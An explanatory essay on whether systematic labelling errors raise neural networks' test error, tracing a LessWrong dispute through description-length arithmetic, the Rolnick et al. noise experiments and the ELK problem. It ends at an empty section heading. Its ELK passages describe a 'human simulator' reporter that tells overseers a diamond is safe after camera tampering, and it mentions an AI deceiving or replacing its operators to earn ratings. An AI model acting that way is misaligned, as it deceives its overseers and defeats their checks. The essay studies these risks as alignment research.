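# Do Systematic Labelling Errors Raise a Neural Network's Test Error?

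## Label noise, test error and short descriptions

In machine learning, label noise means wrong answers in the data a program learns from. Most large datasets contain some. People paid small sums to label pictures on services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk make mistakes, as do programs that take a picture's label from the text around it, and even experts mislabel some items. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of methods for handling label noise, reports that the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0 to 38.5 per cent.

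Some of these errors are accidents and some are habits. A labeller who hits the wrong key will probably hit a different wrong key next time, but a labeller who mistakes slanted 1s for 7s will do so every time. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a neural network trained on such labels will learn the habit and repeat it on new pictures, though it seems natural to expect that it will. This matters to them because developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings, and raters also make habitual errors.

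### Classification and clean test error

In *supervised classification*, a program learns to sort inputs into a fixed number of classes, using examples that somebody has already sorted. The standard exercise is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes, from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Michael Nielsen writes in his working notes on MNIST that many people now think it too small and simple to take seriously. It is still useful for examples, and one of the experiments at the centre of the dispute used it.

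Each training example is a pair: an input x and a label ỹ, where the tilde marks a label that may be wrong. The true label is y, and label noise is any difference between the two. The network is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them so as to lower the average *loss*, a penalty for disagreeing with the labels:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ( f(x), ỹ ), summed over the N training examples

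The training program takes a small random batch of examples, calculates a small change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats. The formula for the loss does not include the true label y, so if a network trained on noisy labels ends up closer to the truth than those labels, it is not because the loss directly rewarded this.

*Clean test error* is the share of new inputs that the trained network gets wrong when scored against true labels. Much of the literature calls it generalisation error, though some authors use that name for the gap between training and test error. Suppose that one digit in ten is a 1, and that the labellers mark a fifth of the ones as sevens because those ones slant. A network that copies this habit exactly makes no mistakes when scored against fresh labels from the same labellers, but its clean test error is 2 per cent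 (a fifth of a tenth). A network that reads every digit correctly would score 2 per cent error against the labellers' answers, so anyone who has only those answers will prefer the wrong network. Experimenters avoid this problem by starting from a set whose labels they trust, corrupting the training labels on purpose, and leaving the test labels unchanged.

### Three ways of spoiling a label

The usual way to write down a pattern of noise is a *transition matrix* T, a square table with one row for each true class and one column for each possible label. The entry T_ij is the chance that an item whose true class is i carries the label j:

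T_ij = P( ỹ = j | y = i )

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal entries T_ii give the chance that a label is right.

*Uniform noise* spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. With c classes and a noise rate τ, every diagonal entry is 1 − τ and every other entry is τ/(c − 1). For the ten digits and a rate of 20 per cent, a handwritten 1 has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its label and about a 2.2 per cent chance of getting each of the nine wrong ones. Some experimenters instead draw the random label from all ten digits, including the true one, so one "noisy" label in ten is correct by chance. This difference led one participant in the dispute into a mistake.

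*Class-dependent noise* has a probability that depends on the true class and on nothing else about the input. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which a labeller more easily confuses with a cat than with a fish. Among digits, a 1 is more likely to pass for a 7 than for an 8. Here is the matrix for a toy task with only ones, fours and sevens, in which a fifth of the ones turn into sevens and nothing else goes wrong:

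| True digit | Label "1" | Label "4" | Label "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Uniform noise is a special case of this in which every wrong label is equally likely. In the opposite extreme, which the survey calls pair noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

*Input-dependent noise* has a probability that varies with the features of the individual input. A single matrix cannot describe it, so the probability of an error is written as a function of the input, ρ_ij(x) = P( ỹ = j | y = i, x ). The labellers who mistake slanted ones for sevens produce this kind of noise. The probability of the label "7" is one for a slanted 1 and zero for an upright 1.

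If a fifth of all ones slant, then averaging over the ones gives exactly the table above. Both cases have the same number of errors, on the same digits and with the same wrong label. But in the class-dependent case, two ones that look alike may get different labels, and nothing in the pictures shows which one was mislabelled. In the slanted case, a network can learn the error because it depends on a visible feature of the picture. According to the survey, most methods for handling noisy labels as of 2020 relied on the assumption that the error did not depend on the picture, because the alternative is hard to model.

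### Reading an answer off a network

A classifier of this kind outputs a probability for each digit rather than a single digit. Its last layer computes the probabilities from raw scores, one per class, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This operation is called *softmax*. For one picture, the network might give 0.8 to "1", 0.2 to "7" and almost nothing to the rest.

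There are two common ways to turn this list into an answer. *Top-1 prediction* reports only the label with the highest probability, here "1". *Sampled prediction* draws a label at random using the listed probabilities, so the answer is "1" four times in five and "7" one time in five, on average. Image classifiers usually use top-1 prediction. Language models, which assign probabilities to possible next words in the same way, often sample.

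The choice can matter a good deal when the labels are noisy. If the noise depends only on the true class, the chance that a picture x carries the label j is

P( ỹ = j | x ) = Σ T_ij × P( y = i | x ), summed over the true classes i

For a picture that is plainly a 1, the sum reduces to a single row of the matrix, which in the toy task is 0.8, 0, 0.2. A network that matched the labellers' frequencies perfectly would output these numbers for every clear 1. With the same parameters, its clean test error on the ones would be zero under top-1 prediction and 20 per cent under sampled prediction.

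### Networks that can fit every label

Modern networks have enough parameters to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Such networks are called *overparameterised*. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which deep networks fitted an entire training set whatever share of its labels the experimenters had corrupted. Training a network until it reproduces every training label exactly is called *interpolation*.

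A network that interpolates the labels of the toy task outputs "7" for a fifth of the 1s in its training set. Nothing about their shape distinguishes these 1s from the others, so the network must tell them apart by accidental details such as a stray pixel. Interpolation doesn't determine what the network outputs for a 1 outside the training set. If the training set contains the same image several times under different labels, no network can reproduce them all, because a network gives one list of probabilities per image. The best it can do is match those probabilities to the proportions of the labels.

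### Description length

The remaining idea comes from information theory, and it gives a meaning to the phrase "a pattern that can be stated in a few words". The *description length* of some data is the number of bits needed to state a rule together with the data that the rule leaves unexplained:

description length = bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions

Someone sending the labels of a hundred handwritten 1s to a colleague who already has the pictures could use the short rule "call every 1 a 1". If the labellers mistook twenty of them for 7s, the sender must also identify those exceptions. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose twenty items from a hundred, so identifying the right set takes about 69 bits. But if the mislabelled 1s are exactly the slanted ones, the sender can replace the list with the clause "but call the slanted ones 7", which might take 30 bits in a reasonable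 code. That is a modest reduction for a hundred pictures, but with a thousand pictures and two hundred errors, the list takes about 717 bits and the clause still takes 30.

The sender might try a third message: "a fifth of the ones, at random, carry the label 7." This is as short as the clause about slant, and knowing the proportion reduces the bits needed for each label from 1 to about 0.72. The number can't go lower because the colleague still doesn't know which ones are mislabelled. The message compactly describes how often the errors occur, but not where. Much of the dispute depends on which of these is meant when an error is called *compactly describable*.

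Having a short description is a property of the labels. To conclude anything about a network from this property, we must also assume that training tends to find functions with short descriptions among those that fit the data. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*, and its strength in real networks is an empirical question.

### How the dispute arose

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable" errors, so a system that faithfully learns from their feedback also learns their errors.

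Zack M. Davis's LessWrong dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is between Doomimir, who holds roughly Yudkowsky's views on AI risk, and Simplicia, who keeps raising deep learning results that she thinks don't fit those views. Simplicia grants that the argument from systematic rating errors sounds plausible "as philosophy", but she cites an experiment in which networks trained on MNIST with twenty noisy labels for every correct one still read the digits well, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why this does not predict that biased ratings will cause "a small performance reduction, rather than ... death".

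Davis first wrote that there were twenty *wrong* labels for every correct one. That is impossible if no wrong label is more common than the correct one, because with ten digits there are only nine wrong labels, and together they can outnumber the correct one by at most nine to one. He corrected the word "wrong" in the comments and gave an example. If two hundred labels drawn at random from all ten digits are added to ten labels that are certainly right, the correct digit ends up with about thirty labels and each of the others with about twenty.

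John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that Doomimir never answers the question, and offered item 20 as the standard reply. Davis answered that he did not think he properly understood item 20 yet. How training generalises from flawed ratings seemed to him a complicated empirical question that an argument about perfect learning could not settle.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, then argued the opposite. He cited a paper on label noise in which accuracy held up even when the wrong labels were skewed towards easily confused classes. He also cited an OpenAI study in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels kept improving as they got larger. Wentworth thought the same two papers, if anything, supported Yudkowsky. The two men argued for several rounds, and other commenters joined in to discuss the OpenAI figures, but neither man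 persuaded the other.

Turner and Wentworth both hedged. Turner first wrote that we do not live in a world where this issue is "a lethality". He later changed the phrase to "an obvious lethality" and added that he still expected labelling mistakes to make some things go meaningfully wrong. Wentworth said he did not think the label-noise experiment was very relevant one way or the other.

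## The view that a short pattern of errors will be learned

The argument that networks will copy habitual errors has an informal version and a mathematical one. The informal version is item 20 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which is on the website of his institute, MIRI. The item combines several claims in a single paragraph.

### Item 20

Yudkowsky begins with the claim that human raters make mistakes that follow patterns. He offers no evidence for this in the item itself, but few would dispute it. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to give an extra point to any answer that sounds confident. Someone who noticed this habit could describe it in a sentence and use it to predict how the raters would score new answers.

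He goes on to claim that the best prediction of the raters' answers includes their mistakes. He calls this a fact about the environment and not about the optimizer, so it should hold whatever kind of program does the learning. For the loss that developers normally use to train classifiers, it is a theorem. That loss charges the network log₂(1/p) bits for each example, where p is the probability that the network gave to the label in the data. (Programs usually take natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) If P(j | x) is the chance that the labellers give picture x the label j, and Q(j | x) is the network's probability for the same label, then

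average charge at x = Σ P(j | x) × log₂( 1 / Q(j | x) ), summed over the labels j

and this sum is lowest when Q equals P. Take the slanted 1s that the labellers always call 7. A network that gives 99 per cent to "1" and 1 per cent to "7" pays about 6.6 bits each time it meets one in training. With the two probabilities swapped it pays about 0.014 bits. Reading the digit correctly costs it more than 450 times as much.

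Yudkowsky writes in item 20 that to learn *faithfully* from human feedback is to learn an unfaithful description of what people want. He does not say that every network learns faithfully. In item 16 of the same list, he argues that training hard on an exact loss does not reliably produce a system that pursues that loss in new circumstances. His example is human beings, whom natural selection shaped for reproductive fitness but who do not explicitly pursue it. Item 20 therefore covers the case where training instils what the raters reward, including their mistakes. Item 16 covers the case where training fails to do so and nobody knows what it instils instead. A finding that networks ignore their raters' habits would not refute item 20, but item 20 would not apply to those networks, and the rest of the list would have to be judged separately.

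Yudkowsky also claims in item 20 that perfectly maximising the raters' rewards would kill them. That claim is about systems that optimise against a learned rating, which a digit classifier does not do. Item 20 also does not depend on deception. Yudkowsky discusses an AI that earns high ratings by deceiving or replacing its operators in item 18, whereas labellers misread slanted 1s without anyone prompting them to.

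The theorem concerns the average loss over an unlimited supply of labels, so it does not determine what a real network will learn from a finite training set. A network that fits such a set perfectly could learn that slanted 1s count as 7s, or it could learn to read digits correctly and memorise the mislabelled pictures as individual exceptions. These two networks would classify a new slanted 1 differently. Predicting which one training will produce requires a reason to expect some perfect fits over others, which the mathematical version of the argument gives.

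### Counting the bits

Under the *minimum description length* principle, a learner should choose the account of the data with the shortest description. *Simple versus Short*, an essay on what simplicity means for neural networks, recommends Peter Grünwald's textbook *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007) for the classical theory.

Write K(A) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes A. Let T be the true rule for reading digits, E the rule that says which ones the labellers get wrong, N the number of labels and q the share of them that are wrong. To keep the sums simple, let there be only two classes, so that an error always means the other label. The learner can describe the labels in either of two ways:

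true rule plus a list of exceptions: K(T) + N × H(q)

true rule plus error rule: K(T) + K(E)

Here H(q) is the average cost, per label, of recording whether it is an exception:

H(q) = q × log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) × log₂( 1/(1 − q) )

The formula for the list leaves out the few bits needed to state q. At an error rate of 5 per cent, each wrong label takes 4.32 bits and each right one 0.074, an average of 0.286 bits per label. The list of exceptions for 10,000 labels therefore takes about 2,864 bits, and an error rule of 100 bits replaces the whole list.

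K(T) appears in both totals and cancels, so how hard the digits are to read makes no difference. The error rule gives the shorter description when N exceeds K(E)/H(q), which for a 100-bit rule at this error rate is about 350 labels. With ten digits instead of two classes, the list may also have to record which wrong label each exception carries. If the errors spread evenly over nine wrong digits, this adds 0.16 bits per label, and a 100-bit rule that also predicted the wrong digits would give the shorter description after about 225 labels.

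The threshold depends heavily on how common the error is:

| Share of labels wrong | Bits per label for the list | Labels before a 100-bit rule pays | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.722 | 139 | 28 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 350 | 17 or 18 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 1,240 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 8,770 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 67,900 | 7 |

An ideal learner needs many more labels before a rarer habit is worth learning, but fewer examples of the habit, because each rarer exception takes more bits to point out. On this argument, an ideal learner with a million labels should pick up a habit that takes 100 bits to describe, even if it spoils only one label in ten thousand.

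A rule for random errors is almost never much shorter than a list of them. There are roughly 2^(N × H(q)) likely ways to scatter the errors among N labels, but fewer than 2^(N × H(q) − 20) programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than the list. So at most about one scatter in a million has a rule that saves more than 20 bits. Even a learner that found such a rule would gain nothing from it on the next batch of labels, where the errors fall in new places and need a new list.

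### Weighting programs by their length

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, turned the same idea into a theory of prediction in the 1960s. His learner starts by giving every possible program a weight of 2^(−length), so each additional bit halves the weight. It then multiplies each weight by the probability the program assigned to the data, and predicts by weighted vote. We can use these weights to say how strongly a given number of labels should favour the error rule.

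Compare the hypothesis "T, with errors exactly where E says" with the hypothesis "T, with errors at random at rate q". The error rule starts with a handicap of K(E) bits. It then predicts every label with certainty, while the random hypothesis gives the labels as a whole a probability of about 2^(−N × H(q)). The odds are therefore

odds for the error rule = 2^( N × H(q) − K(E) )

For the 100-bit rule at 5 per cent, the odds that the errors are systematic are about 17,000 to 1 against after 300 labels, about even after 350, and about 24,000 to 1 in favour after 400. Five more errors in a hundred more labels are enough to turn near-certainty that the errors are accidental into near-certainty that they are systematic.

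This is also why more data helps with random labelling errors but not with systematic ones. If five nearly identical pictures of a 1 each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a wrong label, the majority of their labels will be wrong in about one such group in 860. With fifteen pictures, that falls to about one group in five million, so the errors soon have little effect on a learner that pools similar pictures. But if the labellers habitually misread that kind of picture, all the labels are wrong, whether there are five or fifteen. The exponent in the formula, which favours the labellers' rule over the true one, grows in proportion to N, from about 2,760 bits after 10,000 labels to about 28,500 after 100,000. Buying more labels from the same labellers therefore reduces the effect of their random errors but makes the learner more likely to adopt their systematic ones.

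The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A rule about slant might take 100 bits in one language and 10,000 in another that has no word for slant, which would raise the threshold from 350 labels to about 35,000. But the shortest programs for a rule in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, the size of a translator between the languages, while the saving from the rule grows with every label. For a large enough dataset, the choice of language therefore stops mattering, provided the learner does prefer shorter programs in *some* such language.

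### What the view predicts

Suppose a rule E, which refers only to things visible in the input, picks out exactly the wrong labels, and these make up a share q of the training data. This view predicts that a learner that chooses the shortest total description will apply E to new inputs once N × H(q) is larger than K(E). Its clean test error on new inputs of the same kind will then be about q, and more labels from the same source will not lower it. The error will be the same under top-1 and sampled prediction, because the learner gives high probability to the wrong answer. If the same number of errors are random, the clean test error should instead approach zero under top-1 prediction and q under sampled prediction.

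E must refer to visible things, which rules out many short statements about errors. "The labeller got careless after lunch" is short and may pick out the wrong labels exactly, but a network that sees the pictures without the time of day cannot use it.

For a habit to raise top-1 error, the wrong label must also be more common than the right one on some group of inputs that the learner can recognise. Suppose the labellers misread 40 per cent of the slanted 1s as 7s, and that slanted 1s make up an eighth of the data, so that 5 per cent of all labels are wrong, as before. A rule that marks slanted 1s as doubtful still shortens the description. It reduces the length of the exceptions from 0.286 to 0.121 bits per label, so a 100-bit rule shortens the total description after about 600 labels. An ideal learner will therefore learn the habit and give "7" a probability of 0.4 for a slanted 1. Under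 top-1 prediction, however, it will answer "1" every time and make no errors. An experiment that counts only top-1 answers would miss the habit even if the network had learned it perfectly.

Finally, K(E) is the length of the rule for a particular learner, given the concepts it already has. A program that starts from bare pixels must first build the idea of slant, but one that has seen a great deal of handwriting already has it. If that cuts the rule from 100 bits to 30, the threshold falls from 350 labels to 105. Wentworth made a similar point in the comments on Davis's dialogue, where he continued the argument in Doomimir's voice (he noted that he would not necessarily say all of it in his own). A language model has read much of the internet before any rater sees its output. Davis hoped that this would keep the model close to ordinary human reasoning. Wentworth's Doomimir replied that it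 would, if anything, make the raters' weaknesses easier to learn, because so much human writing is about how people judge things. The arithmetic supports him as far as it goes, since a learner with richer concepts needs fewer examples to pick up a bad habit. Richer concepts should also shorten the description of the truth, but K(T) cancels, so this does not change the threshold.

### Predicting the labeller or seeing as the labeller sees

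The examples so far treat the error as an exception, in which the learner works out how to read digits and then adds a rule about slanted ones. Yudkowsky has something broader in mind when he says that the best explanation of human answers is a "psychological concept". To use invented figures, suppose a rater has fifty habits that each take 100 bits to describe. Separate rules would take 5,000 bits, so a model of the rater's psychology that implied all fifty habits would be shorter if it took 3,000. That model would also predict errors that the rater has not yet had occasion to make, whereas separate rules would only repeat the kinds of error found in the training data.

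Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, drew this distinction in 2015 with the example of a system that labels videos. The system could predict which label a human would assign, or it could connect videos with descriptions directly, roughly as a human brain does. The two methods agree on ordinary videos of apples. They may disagree on a video that contains only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. A system that predicts human labels may answer "apple", because a person might take the money, while the other system would label the video as text.

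Christiano thought that the outcome depended on what kind of simplicity the search favoured. A search for short programs would tend to find the predictor of humans, and a search for small circuits would tend to find the system that sees as humans do. This is roughly because a short program can run for any length of time, so "simulate a person and report the answer" may be a short program even if it takes very long to run. A circuit needs a physical part for every step, so simulating a person would require a large one. A neural network's parameters and steps of computation are both limited, so in this respect it is more like a circuit than one of Solomonoff's programs. If the 2015 argument is right, the bit-counting above is sound for its ideal learner but may overstate how readily a real network models its raters.

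Christiano returned to the question six years later, with Cotra and Xu, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Their harder example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what will happen and what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, learns to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, from the answers people give after watching the video. The designers want a *direct translator*, a reporter that puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right. If a thief has tampered with the camera skilfully enough, the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the picture, but the human simulator still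 reports that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues explicitly connect the problem to label noise, saying that if the people who answer the questions ever make a mistake, training will prefer the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. Each mistake is an exception that the direct translator must list but the simulator need not. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where Christiano describes the same problem for an AI that answers questions about the world, gives two reasons why training might not favour the honest policy. One is predictable errors in the training data. The other is that an AI whose work already requires it to predict people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, but would have to build new machinery to put its own conclusions into words.

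Training only on questions that people answer reliably removes the exceptions, and with them the term N × H(q), but the translator can still be longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues give an example using the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The AI tracks every cell, while the people see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of "objects" that drift, flicker or decay. To translate, the AI must store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, which takes space proportional to the number of cells in an object. To simulate the people, it needs only their rough rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the shorter program. It can also be faster, because the translator has to match patterns cell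 by cell. A penalty on computation would then favour the simulator too, which weakens the reassurance in Christiano's earlier remark about circuits. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the same problem, says that the problem is especially hard when the translation is very complex and the human model is simpler than the AI's own.

The diamond and Game of Life examples show that a learner *could* come to simulate its raters even when they make no mistakes in training. Nobody has shown that it would, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that it would. They look for training methods with no conceivable counterexample, so they count any possible failure against a method, however unlikely. Christiano also wrote in *A naive alignment strategy* that he was reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with both of his reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky makes the stronger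 claim that any learner faithful to the ratings must learn the errors in them, which requires the raters to have made some.

### The premise about trained networks

The derivation is about a learner that compares programs by length. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, does not do this. Applying the result to networks therefore requires the further premise that gradient descent has a simplicity bias. Yudkowsky does not argue for this premise in item 20, although the bit-counting depends on it.

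*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* tries to supply the missing step. It reports a talk whose speaker argued that, under some assumptions, fitting a large enough function by a local method such as gradient descent approximates Solomonoff's procedure with little computation. The function must be able to imitate, passably, a general-purpose computer with limited resources. The speaker conceded that the derivation involved "a lot of hand waving", so the talk is better evidence that the premise deserves to be taken seriously than that it is true.

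*Simple versus Short* takes the opposite view, arguing that the familiar link between simplicity and description length depends on mathematical conditions that neural networks do not meet. The essay instead uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that does cover models like neural networks and measures complexity by how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from a good setting. Length affects this measure, but so do other things. In the essay's example, two programs of equal length fit the data equally well, but the theory may still favour the one that gives the right output even when the machine misreads some of its code. The essay adds that nobody yet understands how Bayesian learning relates to the training of real networks, so even this improved measure may not describe them. It also suggests that singular learning theory could give description length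 a sound mathematical basis for such models, and a commenter credits *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a paper from October 2025, with having done this.

These objections weaken the proof more than the expectation. A network that memorises thousands of exceptions has to devote parameters to them, and small changes to those parameters would spoil the fit, so the list of exceptions is probably complex on the newer measure too. The exact thresholds, however, don't carry over to real networks. The figure of 350 labels applies to an ideal learner with a known language, and the formula doesn't give the corresponding figure for a real network. That figure has to be measured in experiments where the errors follow a rule based on information in the network's input.

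## The view that large networks filter the errors out

Alex Turner thinks older experiments with noisy labels already count against item 20. He wrote to Wentworth that when labellers get something wrong often, "but not most of the time", that fact is a short description of their error. If networks pick up whatever short patterns their labels contain, a network trained on these labels should do worse on new inputs as the mistakes become more frequent. Turner said this does not happen. He called it an easy Bayesian update against item 20 and said that if he and Wentworth could not agree on this, he did not see what they could agree on.

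A Bayesian update multiplies the odds on a claim by a ratio of two probabilities:

new odds on item 20 = old odds × P( accuracy holds | item 20 true ) / P( accuracy holds | item 20 false )

Turner's argument works if someone who believed item 20 should have expected accuracy to fall. Wentworth thinks such a person should have expected accuracy to hold steady.

Turner also did not accept networks trained on *mostly* wrong labels as evidence for item 20. A digit classifier has ten output slots, and only the labels tie a slot to a digit. If most pictures of a 1 are labelled "7", training ties slot 7 to pictures of 1s, and Turner thought that in a sense no learner could avoid this. He also thought the experiments showed a problem with describing deep learning as "faithfully learning a function", the phrase item 20 depends on. In the most extreme experiment, about nine in ten labels were wrong,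 but the network misread fewer than one in ten new digits.

### Diluting good labels with bad ones

That experiment comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which is also the source of Simplicia's question in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. The experiment used standard image classifiers of the time, which were much smaller than today's language models.

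Most earlier studies of label noise took a fixed set of examples and replaced some of the right labels with wrong ones. Adding noise also removed right labels, so either change could have caused a fall in accuracy. To separate the two, Rolnick and colleagues kept every clean label and added α noisy ones for each, so n clean labels became a training set of n(1 + α). In their main experiment, they drew each noisy label uniformly at random from all the classes, including the right one. With ten digits and α = 100, a picture of a 1 has, on average, eleven labels of "1" (the clean one and ten noisy ones that happen to be right) and ten of each other digit.

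They used three datasets. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet they reported top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable. They scored every network on test images with clean labels. The shares of labels in this table follow from α and the number of classes:

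| Dataset and network | α | Labels that are right | Share of each wrong label | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional network | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 101-layer residual network | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer residual network | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top-5) |

A *convolutional* network applies the same small pattern detectors across an image. A *residual* network is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers.

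Turner's claim that nothing much happens needs some qualification, because accuracy did fall as the noise increased. A convolutional network trained on clean MNIST labels typically gets about 99 per cent of the test digits right. An accuracy of 91 per cent means several times as many errors, although the increase is small for a training set with 89 per cent of its labels wrong. The ImageNet result is harder to explain by the balance of right and wrong labels alone, because the network missed the true class with all five guesses on 30 per cent of the images even though the right label was about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one.

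Larger networks generally resisted the noise better. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, got only about 40 per cent of the digits right. As the noise increased, networks with ordinary hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly than the perceptron, and the convolutional network lost it most slowly. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network held up better than convolutional networks with four or six layers. These results are the reverse of what one would expect if extra parameters went into copying the errors. But the networks differ in design as well as size, so the MNIST comparison does not show that size alone made the difference. A convolutional network can recognise the same stroke in different places, which helps it classify different pictures of a digit correctly.

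Rolnick and colleagues did not have millions of extra images, so they reused the ones they had, including each image once with its clean label and α more times with random labels. No network can reproduce such contradictory labels, so the repetition might have produced the good results by making the errors impossible to memorise. To check this, they trained a convolutional network on 2,500 clean MNIST labels and took the noisy examples either from the same 2,500 images or, without repetition, from the rest of MNIST. The results were essentially identical. The rest of MNIST has 57,500 training images, enough for at most 23 noisy labels per clean one, so the check does not extend to α = 100.

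They also varied the source of the noisy pictures. In one version they added images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels. A six-layer network lost about half as much accuracy as when the noisy images came from CIFAR-10. When they added images of pure static, the network lost no accuracy. They concluded that mislabelled pictures of the right kinds of object are in some sense the worst case, and that real collections, which also contain irrelevant pictures, should do less harm.

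### Skewing the errors towards one wrong label

Uniform noise has little pattern for a network to learn. Turner drew particular attention to another experiment, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. Rolnick and colleagues fixed α at 20 and trained 4-layer convolutional networks on MNIST. With uniform noise, each picture then has an average of three right labels out of 21 and two for each wrong digit, as in Davis's example. Rolnick and colleagues skewed the noise with a parameter δ. The noise is uniform at δ = 0, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label is as frequent as the right one. The frequency of the other wrong labels decreases linearly from that of the most common. If the right label still averages three per picture, the wrong labels range from three down to one at δ = 1, and the most common averages about 2.9 at δ = 0.9.

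They tried three orders for the wrong labels. In the first, the most common wrong label was the digit that networks most easily confuse with the true one. They identified these confusions by repeatedly training a network on a small part of MNIST and recording its mistakes. They reversed this order in the second and used a random order in the third. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. The random order lowered accuracy slightly more than the first order did. At δ = 1, accuracy fell from near 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, by Wentworth's reading of the chart.

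This is closer to what Turner needs, because "ones most often become sevens" is a pattern simple enough to state in a short sentence, and the networks did not repeat it on new digits. But the test covers a narrow range. About 18 of the 21 labels are wrong at every value of δ, so the test varies how the errors are distributed, not how many there are. The most common wrong label only goes from two in 21 to three in 21. Evidence about the effect of more errors has to come from the experiments that varied α, which used uniform noise.

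### How wrong labels cancel

Rolnick and colleagues were surprised that training succeeded when so many of the individual steps go in a wrong direction. They suggest it works because the wrong labels roughly cancel within each batch while the right ones add up.

The cancelling is easy to see in a small case. Training changes the network by the average of the changes that would lower the loss on each example in the batch. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, a single example pushes the raw score of class k by an amount proportional to

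push on class k = ( 1 if the label is k, otherwise 0 ) − ŷ_k

where ŷ_k is the probability that the network currently gives to k. An untrained network might give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. A picture of a 1 with the right label then pushes the score for "1" up by 0.9 and every other score down by 0.1. Now add a hundred random labels for the same picture, and suppose they fall evenly, ten to each digit:

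total push on "1" = 11 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.1 = 0.9

total push on "7" = 10 × 0.9 − 91 × 0.1 = −0.1

These are the same numbers as before, so the hundred random labels don't change the total. They make the average 101 times smaller, because the batch now has 101 examples. The network moves in the right direction, but very slowly.

In practice, random labels are not spread evenly among the classes, especially in a small batch. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 examples in most of their experiments. At α = 100, such a batch contains on average 1.3 labels that are certain to be right, and a chance surplus of some wrong label among the others can easily outweigh them. Larger batches should reduce this imbalance, and with a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy under noise improved as the batch grew from 32 to 256 examples. The best learning rate (step size) also became smaller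 as the noise increased, as expected if noise acts like a reduction in batch size. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 1 was best with clean labels but made training unstable with noisy ones.

They then removed chance altogether. In an infinitely large batch, every label would appear in exactly its expected proportion, and the loss for m classes would be

H_α = − 1/(1 + α) × average of log ŷ_true − α/( m(1 + α) ) × Σ average of log ŷ_k, summed over all m classes k

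One can calculate this loss from the clean labels alone. The ŷ_true term is lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 1. The sum is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and its weight grows with α. When Rolnick and colleagues trained the two-layer network with H_α, its accuracy did not fall as α increased. This suggests that the accuracy lost in ordinary training comes from the unevenness of the random labels, not from their average effect. The result is good evidence for cancelling, although training with H_α gives each image its exact expected mixture of labels, which no real dataset would do.

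Rolnick and colleagues say that with large batches, noise shrinks the true gradient without changing its direction. That is exactly right for the untrained network in the example. Later in training, the part of H_α with the sum also pulls confident answers back towards equal probabilities. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the proportions of the labels, which at α = 100 are 10.9 per cent for the right digit and 9.9 per cent for each of the others. Wentworth's main objection to Turner starts from the fact that this lead of one percentage point is enough for a correct top-1 answer.

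Another explanation is that large networks fit clean labels faster than noise, so stopping training early leaves much of the noise unlearned. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a training method based on this observation and cites a proof that, for overparameterised networks, gradient descent with early stopping is robust to label noise. The two explanations are compatible, because if similar pictures mostly push the network in the same direction, it will learn what they have in common sooner than a wrong label on one of them.

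### The price in clean labels

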